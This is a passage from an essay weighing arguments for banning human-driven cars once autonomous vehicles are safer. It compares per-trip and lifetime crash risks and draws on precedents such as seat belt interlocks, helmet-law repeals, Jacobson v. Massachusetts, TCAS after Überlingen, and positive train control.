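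The principle is less demanding than it first appears, because it restricts only the means people use, not their ends. Nobody has to stay at home to protect other people. It doesn't require people to take the bus instead of driving, since a bus is often slower, more crowded and tied to a timetable. It doesn't rule out large SUVs in general either, because they carry more and protect their occupants better in a crash. But Bhargava and Berkey accept that it would be wrong to drive a Hummer, a huge military-style car, among pedestrians when a smaller car would do just as well.

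They admit that a self-driving car cannot give anyone the pleasure of driving. They consider this a modest loss, which the stronger principle requires people to accept, and point out that nobody would excuse a drunk driver because staying sober would have spoiled the evening. People can still drink when they don't have to drive, and drive for pleasure on private roads or race tracks, without endangering strangers. Whether the loss is modest for everyone is discussed under the objections from personal freedom.

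The argument so far concerns what drivers ought to do, but a state is not entitled to forbid everything that is wrong. To defend a ban on new human-driven cars for public roads, Bhargava and Berkey rely on a comparison with mandatory vaccination. They also argue that a state has good reason to restrict a product once a substitute offers all the same benefits, including affordability, and does less unintended harm.

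### Why ordinary driving is acceptable now

Michael Dorf, in his Verdict column, argues less from individual duties than from total harm. He says that saving tens of thousands of lives each year would outweigh the fun of driving, the charm of an old car, and the distress of people who are afraid to ride in a machine. He takes the distress more seriously than the other two and compares it to fear of flying. A ban on human driving would also add some safety, because two self-driving cars about to collide could coordinate to avoid the crash, while a self-driving car facing a human driver can control only its own movements.

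Dorf doubts that a simple total can decide the question, because American law has a "libertarian streak" and lets people skydive even though chess is safer. He answers that the freedom to take risks is weakest where the risk falls on others, and that the standard for a safe enough car rises as technology improves. For example, few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody would now defend selling a car without them, even though drivers could still signal by hand.

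This account describes how standards change, but a driver might still ask why she should lose a permission when she is no more dangerous than before. Müller and Gogoll (2020) begin to answer this in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, where they argue that a state should ban human-driven cars from regular traffic once autonomous cars are significantly safer. They reject the view that ordinary driving is acceptable today because each driver's risk to others is too small to matter. They take a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan, to show that the risk from traffic is not negligible and that people don't accept such risks without some kind of compensation.

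Suppose a man enjoys setting off a device in a busy street, and each time it has a one in nine million chance of killing someone. Most people would want him stopped, although ten miles of ordinary driving carries about the same chance of a death. A plausible reason for treating the driver differently is that other people benefit from human driving, through deliveries, ambulances and the freedom to drive themselves. If machines could provide all of this more safely, other people would get nothing in return for the extra risk from human drivers. The risk would also become more one-sided as people switched to machines, because a passenger who gave up driving would face much more risk from drivers than she imposed on them.

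### The afternoon drive

William Ratoff's *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* (2022) defends the threshold and uses it to reject a mandate. The argument has three lines:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. A person who drives on public roads instead of using a self-driving car violates no third party's rights.
3. Therefore the state may not require people to use self-driving cars.

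The first line is Mill's harm principle, with "harm" understood as a violation of rights. Ratoff favors this reading because a wider one would allow far too much coercion. A divorce can make the other spouse miserable, so a state allowed to prevent every loss of wellbeing could forbid divorce. Ratoff also denies that a large enough benefit can override rights. For example, a government may not confiscate 99.9 percent of Jeff Bezos's property just because the world would be much better off.

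Critics of this reading object that the harm principle settles nothing until someone has worked out which rights people have. Ratoff's argument relies on its second line to establish those rights. Ratoff allows that people may have a moral duty to use the safer machine, so Ratoff could accept everything Bhargava and Berkey say about the individual driver and still oppose their ban.

Ratoff concedes to Sparrow and Howard that people have a right not to bear unnecessary risks, and that this right explains why a state may forbid drunk driving. A risk is unnecessary if some other activity has the same benefits without it, so driving oneself would create an unnecessary risk once good self-driving cars were available. But not every unnecessary risk violates the right. A jogger who could use the treadmill in her garage does nothing wrong by running on the sidewalk, even though she might knock someone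 down and kill him. Ratoff concludes that the right protects people only against significant unnecessary risks, meaning those above some threshold.

Ratoff argues that human driving stays below the threshold by comparing it with driving for fun. Let X be the risk that a human driver places on others over a certain distance, and let Y be the smaller risk from a self-driving car over the same distance. A woman who goes for a drive when she could have watched television raises the risk to others from about zero to X. If she drives to work when a self-driving car could have taken her, she raises it from Y to X, an increase of only X − Y. Because X − Y is less than X, driving to work violates someone's rights only if the drive for fun does too. Ratoff thinks the drive for fun obviously violates no one's rights.

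### Putting numbers on X and Y

Ratoff supports this last claim with American figures for 2014, when 32,675 people died on the roads and vehicles traveled 3,026 billion miles. The paper mistakenly converts these totals to one death per 1.08 million miles. The correct rate is one death per 93 million miles, or 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, which is probably where the "1.08" came from.

The mistake makes Ratoff's case look weaker than it is. At one death per 1.08 million miles, a ten-mile drive would carry a chance of about 1 in 108,000 that someone dies. The correct figure is about 1 in 9 million. The federal rate for 2024, which Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, raises the chance only slightly, to 1 in 8.4 million.

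Even this overstates the risk to other people, because many of those who die on the roads are the drivers themselves. If half are, the chance that a ten-mile drive kills someone else is about 1 in 19 million.

Estimating X − Y also requires a figure for the machine. Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, but Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether deaths fall by as much. The table below is a rough guide based on the assumption that they do. It uses Ratoff's totals for 2014, counts all deaths including drivers' own, and is calculated for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years.

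| Driving considered | Miles | Risk of a death (X) | Part the machine would avoid (X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short trip | 10 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 11 million |
| A drive across the country | 3,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| A year of driving | 12,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 9,500 |
| A lifetime of driving | 600,000 | 1 in 154 | 1 in 190 |
| All American driving in 2014 | 3,026 billion | 32,675 deaths | 26,500 deaths |

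Ratoff's inequality holds in every row, but the margin is small. If the machine is 81 percent safer, a commuter who refuses it adds about four-fifths as much risk per mile as someone who drives for fun. The two risks get closer as the machine becomes safer.

### Which driving the threshold applies to

The table also shows that whether the risk passes the threshold depends on how much driving we count. Ratoff mostly considers single trips and describes the odds of killing someone on a drive around the city as tiny. Few people would call a 1 in 11 million chance significant.

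However, no limit on the risk of a single trip can both allow long sober drives and forbid short drunk ones, as Ratoff's threshold must. Ratoff says that even a road trip across the country violates nobody's rights, so the threshold must be higher than that trip's risk of 1 in 31,000. Ratoff cites 10,497 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2016, which was 28 percent of all traffic deaths, but doesn't say how far drunk people drive. Suppose they drive 5 percent of all miles. Their death rate per mile would then be 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6 times the average, and ten miles of drunk driving would carry about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of a death, roughly a fiftieth of the risk of driving sober across the country.

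Ratoff could avoid this result by applying the threshold to the risk per mile. If the average driver's risk per mile is x, a drive for fun adds x per mile and refusing a self-driving car adds 0.81x. Under the same assumption, sober drivers' death rate is 0.72 / 0.95 = 0.76 times the average, so driving drunk instead of sober adds about 4.8x. A threshold of 2x or 3x would then forbid drunk driving but allow driving for fun and refusing a self-driving car. This supports Ratoff's view that drunk driving is much worse than refusing a self-driving car, and makes "drunk robot" look like an exaggeration. The exact ratio depends on the assumed 5 percent, and it would be lower if we left out drunk drivers who killed only themselves.

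A limit per mile has its own drawback, because it ignores how far people drive. Ratoff's comparison works only when the two drives are the same length. Someone who refuses the machine for a year adds as much avoidable risk as someone who drives about 9,700 miles for fun, which is more than three trips across the country. People who see nothing wrong with one afternoon drive might object to that much added risk.

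Over a lifetime, the avoidable risk of a death is about 1 in 190. If half of the deaths are drivers' own, the risk of killing someone else is about 1 in 380. Most people would not consider a hobby with that chance of killing a stranger harmless, however safe each session was. Another reason to count the whole lifetime is that almost any dangerous habit looks trivial if each instance is judged separately, and a law about how people may travel governs the habit. An argument for judging each trip separately is that people normally violate rights through particular acts. The police stop a drunk driver because of what she is doing that night, and her previous thirty years of careful driving are no defense.

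A legislature would consider the total in the last row of the table, about 26,500 avoidable deaths a year. Ratoff would reply that a large total cannot justify coercion if no individual driver violates anyone's rights. That reply is hard to reconcile with laws that most people accept. States limit exhaust from every car because the total makes people ill, even though the exhaust from one car does not. Müller and Gogoll note that driving differs from burning fuel because it is usually possible to identify the driver who caused a crash. But this difference strengthens the case for restricting human driving, because crash victims are killed by identifiable people.

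A defender of Ratoff could say that the only reason states may limit exhaust is that each driver owes others a fair share of restraint. That duty would also apply to crash risk and would require each driver to give up whatever part of the risk they can easily avoid, which is close to Bhargava and Berkey's principle. The threshold therefore protects human driving only if we judge each person's driving separately from everyone else's, and probably only if we also judge each trip separately from that person's other trips.

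### A glass of wine and a turn signal

Ratoff considers the objection that the argument would also rule out drunk-driving laws, speed limits and mandatory turn signals. He replies that refusing a self-driving car adds much less risk than breaking these rules. The rough figures above support this reply for seriously drunk drivers, but less clearly for milder cases.

Suppose a sober drive for fun imposes a risk X on other people, and a drink multiplies that risk by n. Driving the same distance after the drink adds nX − X = (n − 1)X to the risk of driving it sober, which is less than X whenever n is less than 2. So if the sober drive violates nobody's rights because it adds only X, neither does drinking before a drive when it less than doubles the risk. On Ratoff's principles, the state could not forbid such drinking.

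Ratoff might accept this, since many countries let people drive after a small drink. But the argument also implies that a country would be acting wrongly if it set a stricter limit and stopped drivers whose risk was one and a half times normal. Few people who support drunk-driving laws think the state must wait until a driver is twice as dangerous as normal.

Turn signals are a bigger problem. Ratoff agrees that a state may require them and says that using hand signals instead adds significantly more risk than refusing a self-driving car does. If the machine is 81 percent safer, hand signals would have to raise a driver's total risk by more than 81 percent. Ratoff offers no evidence of this, and it is hard to believe, because many crashes involve no turn or lane change. The same is true of brake lights, working mirrors and most other equipment that protects people outside the car. Each probably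 prevents a much smaller share of crashes than a good self-driving system would, so a threshold high enough to protect human driving would make many ordinary vehicle rules illegitimate.

Lowering the threshold would save these rules, but the afternoon drive might then violate people's rights. Bhargava and Berkey accept something close to this, saying in a footnote that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even now and that current norms give too little weight to the risk. Many readers will find this view harder to believe than the conclusion it is meant to support.

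One can reject Ratoff's comparison without condemning the afternoon drive. Ratoff defines a risk as unnecessary only if another activity has the same benefits without it. A robotaxi ride has most of the benefits of a drive to the office, but watching television doesn't have the benefits of a drive along the coast. Ratoff treats the two cases alike by describing the benefit of the afternoon drive as pleasure, which a person could also get from playing the piano or taking a walk. But a state that cares about freedom has good reason not to tell people which pleasures to pursue. It can let them choose their purposes and still require safer means. This would explain why the law lets people drive for no particular reason but requires them to use turn signals.

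On this view, a commuter has little ground for complaint if the state requires her to use an equally good self-driving car. Someone who drives because she loves driving has a real complaint, because a self-driving car cannot replace that experience. A ban could not easily exempt her on public roads, because the police cannot tell who is driving for pleasure. To accommodate her, the law would have to designate places where people may still drive.

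### Driving off the public roads

Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, reaches a compromise of this kind. Kranak first tries to derive a right to drive from less disputed rights, such as freedom of movement, and finds that this fails. One obvious difficulty is that self-driving cars also let people go where they want, so a ban on human driving could leave their freedom of movement largely intact.

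Kranak then considers the consequences of denying people a right to drive. Some arguments for denying it are paternalistic, and others appeal to externalities, which are harms that an activity imposes on people who don't take part in it. Kranak concludes that a right to drive can be justified on these grounds, but that the harm to others is enough to limit it to non-public roads. Sparrow and Howard agree that people may risk their own lives, and Bhargava and Berkey would leave race tracks and private roads open, so on this point Kranak and the supporters of a ban want much the same law.

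A right to drive manually only on private land or race tracks would not satisfy everyone. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, wants policy to protect people's right "to manually drive and repair" their vehicles, and few of those people could do their driving on a track. The limited right would be worth most to people who own land or can pay for track time.

The state may also have better ways to protect other people than a ban on human driving. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that even if self-driving cars prove less dangerous, many other measures would prevent more fatal crashes. Speed limiters are a difficult example for supporters of a ban because, as Sparrow and Howard recognize, they would greatly reduce deaths, yet the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard expect people to treat self-driving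 cars differently, because a limiter makes a car less useful to its driver, while self-driving software frees her from a chore.

That may be a good prediction about public opinion, but it does not show that the moral case for limiters is weaker. A limiter set to the legal speed limit prevents only illegal speeds and leaves drivers the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey's principle supports limiters at least as strongly as it supports a ban on human driving, since limiters leave drivers every lawful means of reaching their destinations that they had before. A state that bans human driving to protect third parties would therefore have to explain why it had not required limiters first.

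## How earlier safety rules took control away from people

Governments have often restricted people's control for the sake of safety, although seldom as severely as a ban on human driving would. They have required people to wear seat belts and helmets, get vaccinated and obey automatic commands, and sometimes they have backed down. These cases show how much evidence lawmakers had, how much control they took and how people responded, but they cannot settle whether a ban would be right.

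A safety device can become compulsory in three ways. An equipment standard requires manufacturers to build the device into their products. A use law requires people to use it, usually with a fine for those who don't. Liability and insurance costs can also make refusing the device so expensive that almost everyone accepts it, even if no law mentions it.

### Seat belts and the car that would not start

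Federal rules required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, but few people wore them, and advertising campaigns hardly helped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted protection that worked without the driver doing anything, such as air bags. When it became clear that these would be late, NHTSA required an ignition interlock in all 1974 models as a stopgap. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had sat down and then pulled out or latched their belts.

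The agency had little evidence that the interlock would work. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that NHTSA had funded, a comparison of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent in cars with a light and buzzer, and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars.

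On the road, the interlock did better than this study had suggested. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67 percent of people in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars that had only the light and buzzer. The gain then shrank as owners disconnected the interlock. NHTSA's files include an advertisement for a $4.98 gadget called Belt-Mate, with the complaint that drivers had to buckle up a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries before the car would start.

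Congress abolished the interlock requirement in October 1974, fourteen months after it took effect. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, later said that Congress had received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. Gerald Ford called the device an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974). He did not object to every restriction on driving, since the same statement urged drivers to obey the new 55-mile-per-hour speed limit.

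Congress also limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. When NHTSA tested the shorter warning on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers wore seat belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers who had no reminder.

National seat belt use rose from 14 percent in 1983 to 90 percent in 2016, after states passed laws requiring it. The states passed these laws because car manufacturers lobbied hard for them, to avoid a federal requirement for automatic protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in dropping that requirement. The next year Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, brought it back, but offered to cancel it if state belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The states missed that target, so the manufacturers had to install automatic protection anyway, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans.

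In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, whether by an interlock or by fines, but fifteen years later nearly every state fined people for not wearing a seat belt. Enforcement affected how well the fines worked. Around 2002, belt use was 80 percent where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69 percent elsewhere.

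The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's failure on its intrusiveness, the lack of field trials and a public not yet convinced of the value of seat belts. The interlock was also stricter in practice than a seat belt law, because it applied even when someone only wanted to move a car up the driveway, where a police officer would ignore an unfastened belt.

For half a century, Congress has prohibited safety standards that require seat belt interlocks. Until 2012, *49 U.S.C. § 30124* (2009) also forbade standards that allowed manufacturers to use an interlock to comply. The law now permits standards that allow this.

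### Helmets and the evidence from repeal

Motorcycle helmet laws had a similar start but a different result. In 1967 the federal government told states to require helmets for all riders or lose part of their highway money. No state had a helmet law in 1966, and 47 had one by 1975 (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000, *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas*).

Riders' organizations fought these laws in court. *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* describes their argument that the Constitution left riders in charge of their own safety. They won in Illinois, where the state supreme court struck down the law in 1969. When the transportation secretary prepared to penalize the last three states without a full helmet law, Congress removed the penalty. By 1978, half of the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

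These repeals allowed an unusually good test, because researchers could compare the states that changed their laws with nearby states that did not. *The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) used the comparison states to predict how many riders would have died without each change. More riders died than predicted after 23 of 26 changes, and the typical increase was almost 40 percent. If the changes had no effect and each result were an independent coin toss, 23 or more increases would occur about once in 23,000 tries.

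Evidence from single states is weaker. After Texas and Arkansas ended their universal helmet laws in 1997, deaths among motorcycle operators rose by 31 percent in Texas, from 101 to 132, and by 21 percent in Arkansas, from 19 in 1996 to 23 in 1998. Chance could easily produce the Arkansas increase, and would produce an increase at least as large as the one in Texas about one time in twenty. The drop in helmet use is much clearer. Before the repeals, observers found 97 percent of riders wearing helmets in both states. By May 1998, that had fallen to 52 percent in Arkansas and 66 percent in Texas.

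According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025), deaths rose after Kentucky and Louisiana repealed their universal helmet laws. Deaths did not change after Michigan's repeal, but head injuries increased. The report estimates that more than 22,000 riders died between 1976 and 2022 because some states did not require every rider to wear a helmet. Only 17 states and the District of Columbia had universal laws in April 2026, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026). Most state legislatures have decided against a universal mandate despite good evidence that it saves lives.

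Helmet laws mostly protect the riders they restrict, so this history is a poor guide to how voters would regard a rule to protect pedestrians. But it does show that partial mandates can work badly. Texas still required helmets for riders under 21, yet Preusser and colleagues found that helmet use fell among injured young riders too. The institute says police cannot practically enforce laws that cover only some riders. A ban on human driving that exempts enthusiasts could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

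### Whether protected people take more risks

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules had not reduced total deaths on American roads. He reasoned that seat belts and stronger cars made crashes less dangerous for drivers, who then drove less carefully. By his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal crashes. If Peltzman was right, some rules that protect drivers put other people in more danger.

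Later evidence supports at most a weaker version of this claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths across American states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless.

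If protection makes people less careful, riders should become more careful and crash less when helmet laws are repealed. Pennsylvania weakened its helmet law in 2003. The New York Times' *Deaths Soar After Repeal of Motorcycle Helmet Law* reports that deaths from head injuries rose by 66 percent in the following two years, while crashes per registered motorcycle stayed the same. Riders may still have changed how far or how fast they rode, which a crash rate per motorcycle would not fully show.

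A passenger in a self-driving car can't drive more recklessly, so Peltzman's mechanism no longer applies inside the car, but it could still apply to people outside. Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to cut in front of automated cars, and pedestrians to step into the road, once they learn that the cars will always yield. Removing human drivers would end the cutting in but might encourage pedestrians to step out more often.

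### Vaccination and a five-dollar fine

The argument from third-party risk fits compulsory vaccination more closely, because a person who refuses can infect others. Unlike traffic rules, it also interferes with the body. In February 1902, as smallpox spread, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Nearby Boston had 1,596 cases and 270 deaths in its outbreak, according to Academy 4SC's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*.

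Opponents had organized well before then. In *Points on the Repeal of the Compulsory Vaccination Law*, an 1895 speech to the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League, the Brooklyn doctor Fincke objected that New York's law deprived people of the right to their own body and soul. He also questioned whether the danger justified the power, since the city had recorded only 385 cases of smallpox in six months among nearly a million residents.

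Henning Jacobson, a Cambridge minister, refused the smallpox vaccine, saying that earlier vaccinations had harmed him. A court fined him five dollars, worth nearly $150 today, and he appealed, arguing that the law violated his liberty. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). The justices held that liberty does not free a person from all restraint, and that legislatures should make the initial decision about whether vaccination is the best protection against smallpox.

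The ruling also set limits. Jacobson had argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that the statute exempted children whom a doctor certified as unfit for vaccination, but not unfit adults. The justices upheld the law only for an adult who was a "fit subject" for the vaccine. The passage quoted in the Curry TB Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023) adds that courts may step in when a rule is "arbitrary and oppressive in particular cases", and should presume that legislators meant to allow exceptions. *Compulsory Immunization Protects Against Infection* takes this to mean that a state must have an adequate medical justification.

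The way a safety rule is enforced affects how much control people lose. Jacobson could refuse vaccination and pay a fine, because the Cambridge order did not authorize anyone to vaccinate him by force. A ban on human driving could work the same way, with a fine for each trip, but if the fine were small, wealthy people could pay it and keep driving. If the law allowed only cars without steering wheels, nobody could choose to drive and pay the fine.

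Bhargava and Berkey use vaccination to defend a ban on new human-driven cars. They argue that refusing a vaccine or an automated car endangers others and weakens the protection of people who complied. Very contagious diseases stop spreading only when more than 90 to 95 percent of people are immune. Automated cars also become safer as they become more common, because they can coordinate with each other. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that such cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of traffic, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. Each ten-point increase would therefore save an average of about 2,100 more lives a year between 10 and 50 percent, and about 3,000 more between 50 and 90 percent.

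However, the two cases differ in how much room they leave for exemptions. Once enough people are immune, an outbreak dies out even if a few refuse, so a state can allow some exemptions. The estimates for cars show no such threshold. If the pattern continued above 90 percent, exempting the last human drivers would do the most harm, so it would be harder to make exceptions for those with the best reasons to drive.

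Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on human-driven cars is easier to defend than compulsory vaccination because it doesn't touch anyone's body or expose anyone to a new kind of risk. They argue that a passenger faces the same dangers as a driver, only smaller. Their point about bodies is strong, but their point about risk is doubtful, because a software fault could kill a careful passenger in a situation that she would have handled easily herself. Such a death resembles a rare vaccine injury more than they acknowledge. A ban on driving also ends an activity that some people value, while vaccination lets people go on living much as they did before.

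### Commands that pilots and train drivers must obey

Seat belts, helmets and vaccines protect people without making decisions for them, but in aviation a machine's instruction can override a person's. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft. When two airliners come dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

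On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* reports that the Tupolev's crew received two conflicting instructions within seconds of each other: a command to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and an instruction to descend from a controller at the Swiss company Skyguide. The controller repeated his instruction 14 seconds later, and the crew obeyed him. The Boeing's crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had directed. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

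Albright's (2012) *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that American regulations put TCAS first when it conflicted with a controller. The regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, did not cover such conflicts. Two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar contradiction. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the 2002 collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. It also reports that ICAO gave TCAS commands priority over a controller's in November 2003. The conflicting commands were not the only cause, since FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted blame for failings in its training and safety management.

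This is the clearest precedent for ranking a machine above a competent person, but the reasons for it are specific to collision avoidance. The system works only if both crews comply, because a crew that follows someone else's instruction may fly into the other aircraft's escape path. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators called TCAS a "last line of defence". It takes priority for less than a minute, and only over whether to climb or descend. The crew still flies the aircraft, and ICAO lets pilots disregard a command if obeying it would endanger them.

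Positive train control, used on American railroads, acts without waiting for anyone to comply. It stops a train whose engineer is about to pass a stop signal and slows one that is going too fast. Safety investigators had asked for such systems for decades, and eventually counted more than 150 accidents, with over 300 deaths, that the technology could have prevented. In September 2008, a commuter train engineer who had been texting ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress required positive train control the next month.

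Railroads objected to the cost and complexity of positive train control, and Congress moved the deadline for installing it from 2015 to 2018, with extensions to 2020. By the end of 2020, the system covered all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track where the law required it. Engineers still run the trains and have lost only the ability to do things the operating rules already forbade.

### Speed, braking and drunk driving

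Carmakers are now building similar powers into private cars, but they leave the driver more control. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses road signs or maps to identify the speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. Drivers can ignore the warning, press harder if the accelerator pushes back, or switch the system off for that trip.

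In *Need for speed*, Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that the EU should have required speed limiters that drivers cannot override. They cite studies in which such limiters prevented three to ten times as many accidents as warnings did, and estimates that putting them in every vehicle would cut fatal accidents by 25 to 50 percent. They calculate that this would save 7,500 to 15,000 lives a year in the EU, based on about 30,000 annual road deaths. The EU has recently had closer to 20,000, which would reduce the saving to between 5,000 and 10,000 lives, still a large number of deaths to accept so that drivers can break the speed limit.

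American rules for new cars have moved slowly. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a standard requiring automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, in new passenger vehicles from September 2029. The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Manufacturers had already put simpler braking systems in most new cars voluntarily, but their main trade group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, arguing that its requirements were impractical. Under this rule the driver keeps the wheel and pedals, and the car brakes if she fails to.

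In 2021 Congress also ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. NHTSA asked for public comment on how the technology might work, but missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Such a device could stop a person from using her own car, as the interlock could, but it would mainly stop people who are a danger to others and are already breaking the law. That may be why Congress ordered it despite its experience in 1974.

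The interlock's other weakness, stopping people who had done nothing wrong, could still return. Suppose that Americans start 500 million car trips a day and that the detector wrongly stops one sober driver in a million. It would strand 500 people every day, some of them on the way to a hospital. A detector that was right 99.99 percent of the time would strand 50,000. False alarms like the one caused by a bowling ball on the passenger seat helped turn drivers against the interlock, even though it worked.

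### Courts and insurers as a route to a mandate

Courts can also make a device compulsory without a vote by legislators. In March 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could say it had followed normal practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what safety requires.

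Sparrow and Howard predict two kinds of lawsuit that would apply similar reasoning to driving. In one, a person takes the wheel of a car that could have driven itself and seriously injures someone. The victim sues the driver for negligence, and wins if the software would have been much less likely to cause the crash. In the other, a victim sues the manufacturer for selling a car that people can drive by hand. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and Sparrow and Howard think manual control will eventually fail this test. A manufacturer might use contracts to protect itself from lawsuits by its customers, but not from lawsuits by injured pedestrians, who have no contract with it.

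The suit against the manufacturer threatens human driving more than the suit against the driver, because a company that fears thousands of claims may remove the steering wheel from every model. If the driver lost, her insurer would normally pay, as it does for other careless driving, and the ruling would not affect people whose cars cannot drive themselves.

Sparrow and Howard also expect insurers to charge less for cars that nobody can drive, and rental companies to prefer them. This would widen the price gap between riding and driving, but driving would not necessarily become more expensive than it is now. A premium reflects the crashes a driver is likely to be in, and these should become rarer as machines replace the reckless drivers around her. She might pay less than she does today, but more than a neighbor with a robotaxi subscription. Many commuters would give up driving because of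 that difference, but people who loved driving and could afford it could keep doing it.

A price can replace a safety rule only if it covers the cost of the harm. Florida, for example, let adults ride motorcycles without a helmet if they had $10,000 of medical insurance. According to the institute, the average cost of treating a motorcyclist admitted to a hospital with a head injury then rose to nearly $40,000.

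In medicine, liability may take control away from doctors sooner than any ban. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that existing malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once machines are clearly better at it. A doctor must give the care a competent doctor would, and a competent doctor uses the best available test. At first she might combine the program's opinion with her own and do better than either alone, because people and machines make different mistakes. As the program improves, however, overruling it becomes legally dangerous. If she overrules it and the patient dies, the program's correct answer is evidence against her, whereas she has a good defense if the patient dies after she follows it. A hospital might reasonably decide to stop paying for the doctor's second opinion.

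Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau consider this a bad outcome. If machines make most diagnoses, future programs will learn largely from machine-made records that doctors cannot easily check, and the quality of care could decline. They recommend changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. Their prediction depends on the better program being available and affordable, and on courts treating its general record as relevant to a particular patient. But doctors could realistically lose control this way without any legislature, medical board or patient deciding that they should.

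### How far the precedents go

The table below sets out what each rule took away and what it left.

| Rule | What people lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt interlock | Starting the car without a belt | All driving decisions |
| Belt and helmet laws | Traveling unprotected without risking a fine | Driving and riding |
| Cambridge vaccination order | Refusing without a fine | Their ordinary activities |
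| Priority for TCAS commands | Following a controller against the system | Flying the aircraft, and an exception for danger |
| Positive train control | Passing a stop signal or speeding | Running the train |
| EU speed assistance | Ignoring the limit without a warning | Overriding the system |

Each of these rules removed one dangerous option and left the driver, rider, pilot or engineer to do the rest. Supporters of a ban on human driving can use them to show that individual control has never been absolute, and that a state may restrict people who have not yet hurt anyone. The rules give much less support to the claim that a state may remove the human operator altogether.

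The history also doesn't suggest that better evidence leads steadily to stricter rules. The interlock more than doubled belt use but lasted only fourteen months, and many states weakened or repealed their helmet laws even after researchers had counted the deaths. Automation has lasted longer where it takes control from professionals who are responsible for passengers' lives and already work under detailed rules. Doctors and benefits officials are more like pilots than motorists in this respect, so a legislature might find it easier to restrict their control than to stop people from driving. But weaker resistance from doctors wouldn't make a rule right for their patients.

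Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen offer a principle that fits most of the traffic rules. They hold that a state should require a safer design when four conditions are met:

1. The design greatly reduces the harm that people do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm.
2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. The design leaves every significant lawful use possible.
4. No other feasible measure would prevent the harm more efficiently.

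Speed limiters and positive train control meet the third condition because they block only what is already forbidden. A ban on human driving does not, because it would also end sober driving within the speed limit, which is now lawful. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen think that stronger principles are also defensible, so a ban could fail this one and still be justified. But its supporters would have to show that a state may forbid careful people to do something it has always licensed them to do, which supporters of speed limiters do not have to show.

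## Objections from personal freedom

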